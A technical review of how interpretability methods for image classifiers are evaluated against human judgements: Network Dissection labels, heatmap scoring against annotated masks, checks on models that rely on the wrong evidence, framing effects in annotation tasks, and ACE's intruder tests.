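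The cut-off is much more lenient for small things. If door handles cover 0.1% of the pixels, a unit can pass with only about 5% of its marks on door handles. That is far more than chance, but few people would call such a unit a door-handle detector. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single unit's label.

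### What the labels showed about networks

Bau and colleagues first tested whether single units are more interpretable than other directions in the activations. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those units. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed the same if every direction were equally interpretable. This suggests that training aligns some concepts with single units. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so a network could undo it and produce the same outputs. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification while matching human labels to very different degrees.

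Early layers mostly contained detectors for colours and textures, and later layers contained more detectors for objects and parts. Among four architectures, ResNet had the most detectors and AlexNet the fewest. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves finding several objects in it. A network trained to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet but barely changed its accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%).

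To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images per unit, with the regions where the unit responded most strongly. The workers said whether a phrase described most of these regions. The check covered only units with a human-written description that workers had already accepted, including 194 of the 256 units in the last layer. For these 194 units, workers accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection, and a second group accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Network Dissection's labels did worse there because Broden has few concepts that describe the simple patterns first-layer units respond to.

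A check like this is lenient. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. Given pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. "Animal" describes those three pictures as well as "pet" does, so someone who sees only the strongest responses can't tell that "animal" is too broad. Intersection over union also counts the animals that the unit ignores, so "animal" scores only 0.5, compared with 1 for "pet" and 0.67 for "dog".

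Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed, including intersection over union. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, so the result supports Network Dissection's choice of measure but not its choice of concepts.

### Missing concepts and mixed units

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it responds to something Broden doesn't include. It may also get the wrong label, since the procedure always picks the best match available. For one AlexNet unit, people wrote "windows" but the procedure chose "chequered".

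The mismatch is worse when the network and the labelled images cover different subjects. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, to examine a classifier of bird species. The best matches for its units included "pool table" and "car", which are irrelevant to identifying birds.

La Rosa and Gilpin's method lets the user list any concepts and uses a segmentation model to mark them in the images. A hundred people rated, from 1 to 5, how many of an explanation's concepts were relevant to the classifier's task. For the bird classifier, explanations based on ADE20K averaged 1.51 and those from the new method averaged 4.30. The gap is unsurprising, because the researchers had tailored its concept list to birds.

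The more informative comparison used a scene classifier and ADE20K images, which have human labels. The units' strongest activations had similar average overlap with the segmentation model's masks (0.079) and with human masks (0.070), but the two sets of masks led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the segmentation model also labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Using a segmentation model makes the vocabulary more flexible, but it also adds that model's mistakes to the answer key.

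A single label is also inadequate for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Compositional explanations, an extension of Network Dissection, allow labels such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that starts with the single concepts that overlap most with the unit, combines each with every other concept, keeps the best few results and repeats until the labels reach a maximum length. The longer labels describe mixed units better, but trying so many combinations makes accidental matches more likely.

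Sparse autoencoders address mixed units by giving researchers learned features to label instead of individual units. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features from DINOv3 with the ADE20K labels. On almost all measures, sparse autoencoder features matched the labels better than older methods for decomposing activations did.

A concept may still be spread over several features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of "striped belly", which one feature for stripes and another for bellies might represent together. They match each concept with a small group of features. They start with the feature that best predicts which images have the concept, then add features that cover the images still missing, and stop when the match no longer improves.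 Because a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a good match by chance, they subtract the score of an untrained sparse autoencoder.

A match can also be a mere correlation. A feature that responds to water might match "webbed feet" because the two often appear together. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and tested whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to these changes, so choosing by matching score alone would have favoured the less reliable dictionaries.

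Colin and colleagues also object that Network Dissection treats alignment with a concept as interpretability. A unit can pass the cut-off even though most of the area it marks lies outside the concept, and someone who looks at its images may not guess the label. People may also easily understand a unit for which the dataset has no word. In their study of six models, Colin and colleagues measured how far the regions a model relied on overlapped with the regions people attended to. This overlap did not correlate significantly with how well participants could locate or describe the model's features (the correlations were 0.14 to 0.30). This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and it doesn't test the Broden labels directly, but it doesn't support using overlap with human-attended regions as a substitute for testing whether people understand the features.

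### Scoring heatmaps against layered masks

Network Dissection matches each unit to the concept that fits it best. A heatmap benchmark instead starts with a class, such as "dog", and people mark the regions the heatmap should cover. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018) introduced an early benchmark of this kind for images and texts. The 2021 version by Mohseni and colleagues contains 1,100 photographs, 1,000 from the PASCAL VOC dataset and 100 from ImageNet.

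The answer key for each photograph is a layered mask that combines outlines drawn by ten crowd workers. Each worker first marked two images as practice and an attention check, then ten from the benchmark. A different instruction might have produced different masks.

To score a heatmap, they scale the heatmap and the mask to values between 0 and 1 and average their absolute difference over all pixels. The score is 1 minus this average. Unlike intersection over union, this score needs no threshold to decide which parts of the heatmap count.

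The photograph of the dog on the lawn, divided into six patches, shows how the choice of mask matters. Suppose all ten workers mark the head, five mark the two body patches, two mark the paws and nobody marks the two lawn patches. The layered mask then has the values 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. A plain object mask gives every dog patch a 1 and every lawn patch a 0.

| What the heatmap marks at full strength | Score, layered mask | Score, plain object mask |
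|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The whole dog | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One patch of lawn | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The heatmap of the head scores highest with the layered mask, while the heatmap of the whole dog scores highest with the plain mask. The last row also shows a weakness in the measure. A plain average over all pixels usually gives a heatmap with no overlap a score above 0, because pixels that both the heatmap and the mask leave blank count as agreement. Mohseni and colleagues, however, write that such a heatmap has an error of 1, which would make its score 0. If an object fills a tenth of the photograph, a heatmap that marks a single wrong spot still scores about 0.9 against the plain mask. Scores for small and large objects are therefore hard to compare.

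For the Grad-CAM heatmaps of cats and dogs, scores from the two kinds of mask correlated at 0.90, although those from the layered mask agreed better with people's ratings. No rater gave any heatmap less than 3 out of 10, even though some heatmaps scored below 0.3 against both masks. In these cases the photograph contained several animals and the heatmap marked only one. Raters may not have noticed the omission, or they may have thought one animal was enough to justify the label.

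A second group rated heatmaps from LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used in their husky study, for the same photographs and classifier. LIME divides an image into small regions, hides different combinations of them and estimates how much each region affects the output. Its heatmaps look blocky, while Grad-CAM's are smooth. People rated LIME's heatmaps lower, and the relationship between ratings and mask scores differed between the two methods. Mohseni and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards a certain visual style. It could also mean that the ratings reflect something useful that the masks don't capture, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

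### When the model really uses the background

If the classifier recognises dogs by the grass, the heatmap that marks the lawn is the most faithful of the three in the table, but it gets the lowest score with either mask. Using the same classifier for every method doesn't solve this, because the method that hides the classifier's reliance on grass still scores highest.

The problem was known well before 2021. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human intuition. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) described human annotations as valuable for judging whether an explanation is meaningful to people, but cited evidence that models that answer questions about images don't attend to the same regions as people.

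*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated how much the model can affect the score. An earlier benchmark had found poor agreement between heatmaps of chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines, which seemed to reflect badly on Grad-CAM and similar methods. Baniecki and colleagues trained a network on the same task, then fine-tuned one version to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps inside the radiologists' outlines and another to produce them outside.

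The table shows the results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and for enlargement of the cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to one without it. The hit rate is the share of X-rays in which the heatmap's hottest point is inside the outline.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate |
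|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Fine-tuned towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Fine-tuned away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Fine-tuned towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Fine-tuned away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

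The explanation method was Grad-CAM throughout, and the fine-tuned networks were about equally accurate, yet Grad-CAM could appear excellent or useless depending on the network. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks measure the combination of model and method.

Their experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned networks began to use different evidence. The training acted directly on the heatmaps, so a network could have learned to produce different heatmaps while diagnosing the X-rays in much the same way. The hit rate would then be misleading about both the model and the method. The effect was also smaller in a larger experiment with three networks and four other attribution methods, where the two kinds of fine-tuning usually changed the overlap scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

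The objection matters less for Network Dissection, because its answer key doesn't specify what a unit ought to respond to. A unit that responds to grass gets the label "grass" and counts as a detector. And because Bau and colleagues set out to compare networks, they wanted a score that depends on the network.

### Using the score to examine the model

If the score depends on the model, researchers can use it to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) compares a heatmap with a human-marked region using three measures: the share of the human region that the heatmap covers, the share of the heatmap that lies inside the human region, and the intersection over union. Suppose the dog covers 40 patches. A heatmap that marks ten patches, all on the head, covers a quarter of the human region and lies entirely inside it. A heatmap that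 marks the whole dog and 40 patches of grass covers all of the human region, but only half of the heatmap lies inside it.

Combining these scores with whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns, which researchers can use to sort thousands of images.

| What the heatmap covers | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Almost exactly the human region | Human aligned | Confuser |
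| Only part of the human region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The human region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly other parts of the image | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Boggust and colleagues tried this with a dermatologist and a skin-lesion classifier. When the images were sorted, the classifier seemed to rely on the surrounding skin or on artefacts in many of them. Some of these artefacts appeared only in images of benign lesions, so relying on them helped on this dataset but would be unreliable in a clinic. The dermatologist had tolerated a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were. The session involved one person and lasted 30 minutes, so it illustrates how the tool can help but doesn't measure how often it does.

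The dermatologist was more interested than worried when the classifier used both the lesion and the skin around it, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. The human outline may therefore leave out valid evidence, so a low score doesn't prove a mistake, though it is a reason to look more closely.

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average these scores over a dataset to get one number for a model. They first tested the idea on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. They trained one classifier on images where the colour revealed the digit and a second on images where the colour was random. Both were accurate on test images where the colour revealed the digit (99.6% and 98.1%), but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first classifier and 69.9% for the second. When they made the test colours random,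 the first classifier's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

In a more realistic test, they trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs where people with black hair were much more likely to be smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on similar photographs, but the heatmap's hottest point never fell on the mouth. With balanced training data, the hottest point fell on the mouth in 26.3% of images. Even this score is low. The classifier may be poor, but it may also be using the eyes and cheeks, as people do when they recognise smiles.

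Bang and colleagues therefore trained three classifiers on the balanced data and compared each one's heatmaps with separate masks for parts of the face. All three classifiers were 92% to 93% accurate. The hottest point fell on the mouth in 84% of images for one classifier, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which seemed to rely more on the nose. They would have received very different scores if the mouth had been the only answer key. Using several masks gives a better description of a model, but someone still has to decide which regions are acceptable evidence.

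This use of the score depends on accurate heatmaps. Boggust and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question, while Bang and colleagues argue that averaging over many images reduces the effect of occasional errors. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. A method that only traces outlines, as Guided Backpropagation nearly does, could give any model good scores on plain backgrounds, even one that has learned nothing. In a comparison of up to 195 ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found average overlaps between 0 and 0.2 with one attribution method and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM. They advise comparing models only with the same method and warn that even then the scores of transformers and convolutional networks may not be comparable.

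### Testing methods on models with known evidence

To evaluate the method itself, researchers need to know what the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) approaches this by controlling the images. Its dataset consists of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background contains no information about the shape, so a heatmap that marks the background is clearly wrong. The answer key is the shape's area, which assumes that the model uses the whole shape. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind using a dog's outline in an ordinary photograph, but it can still be wrong. One corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle, and a faithful heatmap that marked only that corner would lose points for missing the rest.

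Two models can be equally accurate on the same data while using different features, so controlling the data doesn't fully determine what a model has learned. For tables of numbers, *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs each artificial dataset with a model that its developers built by hand. They know which inputs matter because they chose the calculation. But such models are much simpler than the networks people want to explain, and a method that works on them may fail on a large vision model.

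Researchers can also get the answer key from a trained model's behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a method that changes one part of an image at a time and measures how the prediction changes. If replacing the grass changes the output more than replacing the dog's head, the grass counts as more important, regardless of what people would have marked. However, someone has to choose the parts in advance, and a single score for the head can't show whether the ear or the muzzle mattered.

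These tests also make low scores on ordinary photographs easier to interpret. If a method reliably finds the evidence in models where researchers already know what that evidence is, they have more reason to attribute a heatmap that misses the human-marked region to the model rather than the method. *SVD-Fusion CAM* also applies the random-weights check of Adebayo and colleagues, which works on any trained network. This check is useful because a method can get good overlap and faithfulness scores while depending very little on the model.

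## How the wording and format of the task change the answers

An answer key made from people's judgements also depends on how researchers asked for those judgements. Two examples are the vague Berkeley instruction and whether researchers fixed the number of segments or let people choose it. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording, format or context of the question while the image stays the same.

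### Shifts and random disagreement

Framing can change the average answer, the amount of disagreement, or both. Suppose researchers ask people to "mark the dog" in the photograph of the dog on the lawn, and 70% include the paws half hidden in the long grass. When the instruction is "mark the parts of the dog you can see clearly", 30% include them, so a majority vote gives the opposite result. But two randomly chosen people agree about the paws 58% of the time with either wording (0.7² + 0.3²), so a measure of agreement would show no change.

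More participants would make each percentage more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 14 percentage points with ten people and 1.4 with a thousand. The 40-point gap between the wordings would remain, because participants are answering different questions. Neither answer is wrong in itself, but the shift becomes a bias when researchers ask one question and interpret the answers as if they had asked the other.

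### Looking, pointing and drawing

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) collected human attention maps for the same photographs in three ways. Their 25 participants sorted 60 photographs into six categories by pressing a key. The photographs showed single objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), with 20 in each of these three groups.

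In the first block, an eye tracker recorded where people looked while they chose a category (spontaneous gaze). In the second, they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision (gaze-pointing). In the third, they chose a category and then drew a polygon around the relevant area with the mouse.

The researchers added up all participants' data for each photograph and task, and kept the 5% of the image with the highest values. They did the same with the Grad-CAM heatmap of a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. They compared the resulting regions using the Dice score, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. Because every region covered 5% of the image, the score equals the share of one region that lies inside the other. Two regions placed at random would score about 0.05. The researchers also calculated the correlation between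 the full maps.

| Human task compared with Grad-CAM | Dice, objects | Dice, indoor scenes | Dice, landscapes | Correlation, objects | Correlation, indoor scenes | Correlation, landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For objects, drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM significantly more than either kind of gaze did. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze overlapped least. For landscapes, all three scores were low and did not differ significantly, and the drawing score was about what random placement would give. A researcher who tested only objects, such as lighthouses and windmills, would get a much better result for the network by asking people to draw than by recording their gaze, but would not see this advantage with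 landscapes such as deserts.

The tasks give different results partly because people look at things they would not select on purpose. Participants looked at boats near lighthouses, for example, and tended to look at the centre of landscapes even when nothing informative was there. Drawing avoided these distractions, but participants had to decide for themselves how much to include. In the desert images, some outlined nearly all the sand and others outlined an arbitrary patch.

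The correlations lead to a different conclusion about image type. Drawings correlated with Grad-CAM more strongly than gaze did for all three image types, and the difference was similar for each. The Dice score depends only on where each map peaks, while the correlation also reflects how attention spreads over the rest of the image. Drawings for landscapes were often broad, and so were the Grad-CAM maps, which could have raised their correlation. Müller and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because drawings also correlated better with gaze for indoor scenes and landscapes than for objects, even though the areas differed more in size.

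It is harder to tell how much of the difference between tasks is a systematic shift and how much is random disagreement. The peaks of the drawing and spontaneous-gaze maps had a Dice score of 0.57 for objects but only 0.17 for landscapes. People may select different parts of a desert when they draw, or the peak of a fairly flat map may move whenever different people take part. Comparing two random halves of the participants within each task would help separate these explanations. If the landscape maps from two halves who both drew also had a Dice score of only 0.17, random disagreement could explain the low score without a shift.

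The researchers reported the total area that anyone selected, which they treat as a sign of how much the answers varied. For drawing, it was 14% of the image for objects, 74% for indoor scenes and 61% for landscapes. For spontaneous gaze, it was between 11% and 23%. Total area is an imperfect measure of disagreement because if all 25 people outlined the whole desert, they would cover a large area and agree perfectly, whereas a gaze map counts only a small circle around each point where someone looked. The different drawing strategies the researchers observed are better evidence of disagreement.

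The order of the tasks was also the same for everyone, so participants had seen each photograph twice before they drew on it. The two gaze tasks produced similar maps, but people may have looked again at places they remembered. When the researchers analysed only the first fixation in each trial, the average overlap between the gaze tasks rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58. This doesn't rule out an effect of memory, because participants already knew the photographs when the second task began.

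Müller and colleagues recommend asking people to draw the relevant area when it is easy to identify, and tracking their eyes when the choice of area is a matter of preference, because gaze maps vary less. But gaze may be consistent partly because people share habits such as looking at the centre, and adding participants would only measure those habits more precisely. Müller and colleagues also warn against choosing the task whose results agree best with the network, since the comparison is meant to test that agreement.

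*VISER* (2026), which uses human attention to train detectors of fake irises, similarly distinguishes gaze as a physiological signal from hand annotation as an expression of conscious intent. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) uses only eye-tracking maps as the ground truth for comparing several kinds of network, so its scores measure similarity to gaze specifically. *TDSal* (2026) predicts where people look during a given task, and does not use free-viewing benchmarks as direct baselines, partly because their tasks and annotation methods differ.

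### Classifying images from small segments

Similarity between two maps doesn't show whether either one marks useful information. In a companion study, *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph, then asked people and the network to classify what remained. The visible segments came from gaze-pointing, drawing, Grad-CAM or XRAI, an attribution method that divides an image into regions and scores each one.

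Participants saw a category name for one second, then a segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the main version, a wrong name always came from the same type of image as the segment, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network chose from 365 categories, and its answer counts as correct in the table if the right category was among its top five.

| Source of the segment | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects | Network correct, indoor scenes | Network correct, landscapes |
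|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze-pointing | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The tasks were too different to compare overall accuracy, but how the segment types ranked within each task is informative. For objects, people and the network both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, which is less distinctive than the top. For landscapes, both did somewhat better with Grad-CAM, although neither difference is convincing on its own.

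When the segments were chosen by people, participants classified objects about equally well from gaze and from drawings, but the network recognised 7 objects from gaze segments and 16 from drawings. The network also did much better with the drawings than with Grad-CAM segments, which are supposed to show what it relied on.

Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the shape of the gaze segments, which were often scattered blobs with sharp edges, while people could ignore the shape and use the content. They did not test this, but one could do so by displaying the network's own evidence as similar blobs and checking whether its accuracy falls. Without such a test, the result doesn't show that drawings contain better evidence than gaze. It also doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network, because a photograph that is 95% black is unlike anything in the training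 data.

In an earlier version of the human task, a wrong name could come from any other category, so participants could often answer by elimination. The error rates for objects were 11.9% for Grad-CAM and 9.2% for XRAI, which was not a significant difference. With wrong names that were harder to rule out, the rates were 15.0% and 7.5%, and the difference was significant. Both versions used the same segments, but each had a different group of 24 participants, so some of the change may be due to chance. Adding participants to the easier version would have made its error rates more precise, but would not have made it a better test of whether people recognised the segment.

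### Familiar images and upside-down images

People's knowledge of what they are looking at can also change how they divide it. In *Investigating the Influence of Data Familiarity* (2016), Gurari, Sameki and Betke asked crowd workers to outline the largest and most central object in 100 everyday photographs and 305 biomedical images, mostly of cells. Five workers outlined the object in each image. The researchers scored each outline by its intersection over union with a majority vote of expert drawings.

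Very poor outlines were more common for the everyday photographs, even though the objects were familiar. Of the 500 outlines of everyday objects, 25 scored below 0.2, compared with 4 of the 1,525 outlines of biomedical objects. Most of the workers who drew these poor outlines had chosen a different object from the experts rather than been careless. In a photograph of a basket of eggs, for instance, someone could outline one egg, three eggs or the basket. This may happen less with biomedical images because someone who doesn't know what a cell contains may see only one thing to outline.

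The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers repeated the task with the everyday photographs upside down. The outlines matched the expert drawings significantly better and varied less, and workers took an average of 61 seconds instead of 73. The median score barely changed, and the improvement came mainly from fewer poor outlines, which suggests that turning the photographs upside down reduced disagreement about which object to outline. Gurari and colleagues think that workers were less distracted by what the objects were, but did not measure this. Only three workers took part in both conditions, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

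Some of the remaining errors were consistent across workers, who chose a different object from the experts in several upside-down photographs. Adding workers to a majority vote would reduce the effect of scattered errors, but if the experts are right, here it would only strengthen the wrong answer. Gurari and colleagues ask what should count as the truth when most of the crowd disagrees with the experts.

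Turning photographs upside down is useful when people are asked to trace a specified object, but it may be a poor way to study visual grouping. If people group a dog's head and body partly because they recognise a dog, making the dog harder to recognise could remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

### What the judgement is for

Telling people what an image is for can also change their answers. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked nine people to rate computer-generated images from 1 to 4 as a picture for a presentation, a phone background or a T-shirt graphic. The images came from 1,338 text prompts. Three people rated the images for each prompt in each context, and nobody rated the same prompt in two contexts.

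One picture of a hedgehog received ratings of 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background, and 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt graphic. The average rose from 2 to 3.33, but the three people who rated it as a phone background also disagreed with one another. Three ratings per context for a single image are too few to tell whether the context caused the change.

Dutta and colleagues therefore measured agreement over all the prompts, using an adapted Krippendorff's alpha. Within a context, they compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two. Alpha was 0.35 for phone backgrounds, 0.44 for presentations and 0.45 for T-shirts. Between contexts, they compared the average ratings of the two groups of three. Alpha was 0.29 for T-shirts and phone backgrounds, 0.30 for phone backgrounds and presentations, and 0.46 for presentations and T-shirts.

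An average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so if the context made no difference, agreement between contexts should be higher than agreement within them. It was lower for both pairs that included phone backgrounds, which suggests that the context shifted the ratings in addition to the ordinary disagreement. The 0.46 for presentations and T-shirts is only slightly higher than the values within those contexts, so the context may have caused a smaller shift there too. But alpha can fall either because people rate all phone backgrounds more harshly or because they prefer different images as backgrounds, and only the second would change which images are rated best.

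Only nine people took part, and they judged suitability rather than grouping. A stated purpose could plausibly affect grouping in a similar way. For example, people might keep a dog's head and body together if asked to cut the dog out of a photograph, but separate them if asked to label its anatomy.

### How the heatmap is drawn

The way an explanation is displayed can affect how people judge it. Mohseni and colleagues suspected that their raters preferred smooth Grad-CAM heatmaps to blocky LIME ones, but the two methods also marked different areas. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) avoided this problem by displaying the same Grad-CAM maps as coloured heatmaps, contour lines or binary masks that show only the pixels above a threshold.

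Each of the 90 participants saw one kind of display. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of a map with different display settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and selected every version they thought captured the object well. The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly.

Participants accepted more versions when the map overlapped better with the object, but the size of this effect depended on how the map was displayed. For each increase of 0.1 in intersection over union, they accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. Contours and heatmaps show which parts of the marked area matter most, so participants could disregard faint areas outside the object, whereas a mask gives the whole marked area equal weight.

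Participants were more tolerant of maps that covered too much, accepting an average of 3.6 of the nine versions, than of maps that covered too little, where they accepted 2.4. For maps that covered too much, the average was 4.2 when they were shown as contours, 3.9 as heatmaps and 2.6 as masks. Because the type of display shifts the average answer, a larger sample would not make ratings of masks interchangeable with ratings of heatmaps. A fair comparison between two attribution methods would use the same type of display for both.

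In pilot experiments, participants saw one map at a time, and their answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. Zhao and colleagues therefore showed the nine versions together, in random positions, to give people a basis for comparison. This makes the task easier, but it also makes the answers relative, so someone may accept a mediocre map when the other eight are worse.

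### Controls for framing effects

Researchers can measure a framing effect by changing one part of the question and keeping the rest the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a small test in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating changed by 17.7 points on a scale from 1 to 100, although the change was statistically significant for only one pair.

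That test compares the average ratings of the two wordings, which is better than looking only at how much each person's rating changed. A person might rate the same wording differently on two occasions. These random changes tend to cancel out in the average, while a shift in one direction remains.

The same approach would work for same-or-different questions about two patches. Researchers could ask one randomly assigned group whether the patches "belong to the same object" and another whether they "belong together". For each pair of patches, they would compare the difference between the groups' shares of "same" answers with the difference between two random halves of one group. If the groups differ no more than the halves do, there is no evidence that the wording changed the answers. If they differ more, the researchers have to decide which question they want to ask.

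Testing the wording in advance can prevent confusion. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) reports a survey of 298 professional annotators, who considered poor instructions the main cause of problems in their work. The *Segment Anything* researchers completed 30 annotation tasks themselves to find difficult cases and improve their guidelines. A pilot with people like the eventual participants is a stricter test, because researchers already know what they mean by "object".

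Asking people whether a task is ambiguous is not an adequate substitute for a pilot. Gurari and colleagues asked crowd workers to predict whether everyone would choose the same object to outline in an image. The workers correctly identified 81% of the unambiguous everyday photographs, but only 51% of the unambiguous biomedical images. They also missed some ambiguities in the everyday photographs.

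Even a clear instruction is only one of several ways to ask the same question. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) tested several instructions for marking "important" words in the same texts, including vague ones with and without example annotations. Researchers who score heatmaps could likewise collect both drawings and gaze data for a subset of the images. If one attribution method scores higher than another against both types of data, the result is less likely to depend on the task. If the ranking changes, reporting the two results separately is more informative than averaging them.

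Randomising the order and position of the items turns some systematic shifts in the answers into random variation, whose effect can be reduced by adding participants. If people tend to favour the first heatmap they see, a method that always comes first has an unfair advantage. With a random order, each method gets this advantage about equally often. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) describes a study in which participants marked relevant regions in seven artworks and ranked heatmaps from seven methods. The study randomised the order of both the image-class pairs and the heatmaps for each person. But participants always marked the regions before they saw the heatmaps, so their own marks may have influenced their rankings. Having a randomly chosen half of the participants rank the heatmaps first would show whether this happened.

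Randomisation doesn't help with anything that is the same for every participant, such as the instruction. Other researchers can judge the instruction's effect only if they know its exact wording. The documentation for *Segment Anything* gives the high-level instruction, to segment "every possible object", and notes that the guidelines also included visual examples. Examples can influence answers as much as wording does, so they belong in the report too, along with the time limit, task order and display settings.

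## Asking people whether a method's own groups of image regions hold together

Some interpretability methods automatically sort image regions into groups. Researchers can then show people a group and ask whether its members belong together, without first collecting a set of correct groupings. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues did this for their method, ACE. ACE groups regions from many photographs, so people have to judge whether regions from different images show the same kind of thing.

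### How ACE forms its groups

ACE looks for the concepts a classifier associates with one class, such as "police van". Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 classes recognised by Inception-V3, a convolutional network, using 50 photographs per class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the surrounding area with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
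3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations, and keep only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Discard clusters that have few members or come from only a few photographs.
5. Calculate how important each remaining cluster is to the class.

The importance score comes from an earlier method, TCAV. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cluster, then calculates the share of the class's photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

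Fifty photographs produce 7,250 segments, and the third step keeps at most 1,000 of them. Each finished group contains only its most typical members, so it looks more uniform than the original cluster.

### The intruder and naming tests

In an intruder test, people see several images from one group and one from elsewhere, and pick the one that does not belong. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants six images per question. After four practice questions, participants answered 15 questions that used ACE's groups and 15 that used hand-labelled concepts from Broden, the image collection used in Network Dissection.

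On average, participants found the intruder in 14.9 of the 15 ACE questions and 14.6 of the 15 hand-labelled ones. Guessing would give 2.5 out of 15. ACE's groups were clearly coherent, but both scores are too close to the maximum to show which kind of group is better. ACE may also have had an advantage because it had removed its less typical segments. One of the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019) points out that "car" is a meaningful concept even though cars can look very different. A test of visual similarity favours narrow groups over broad ones like this.

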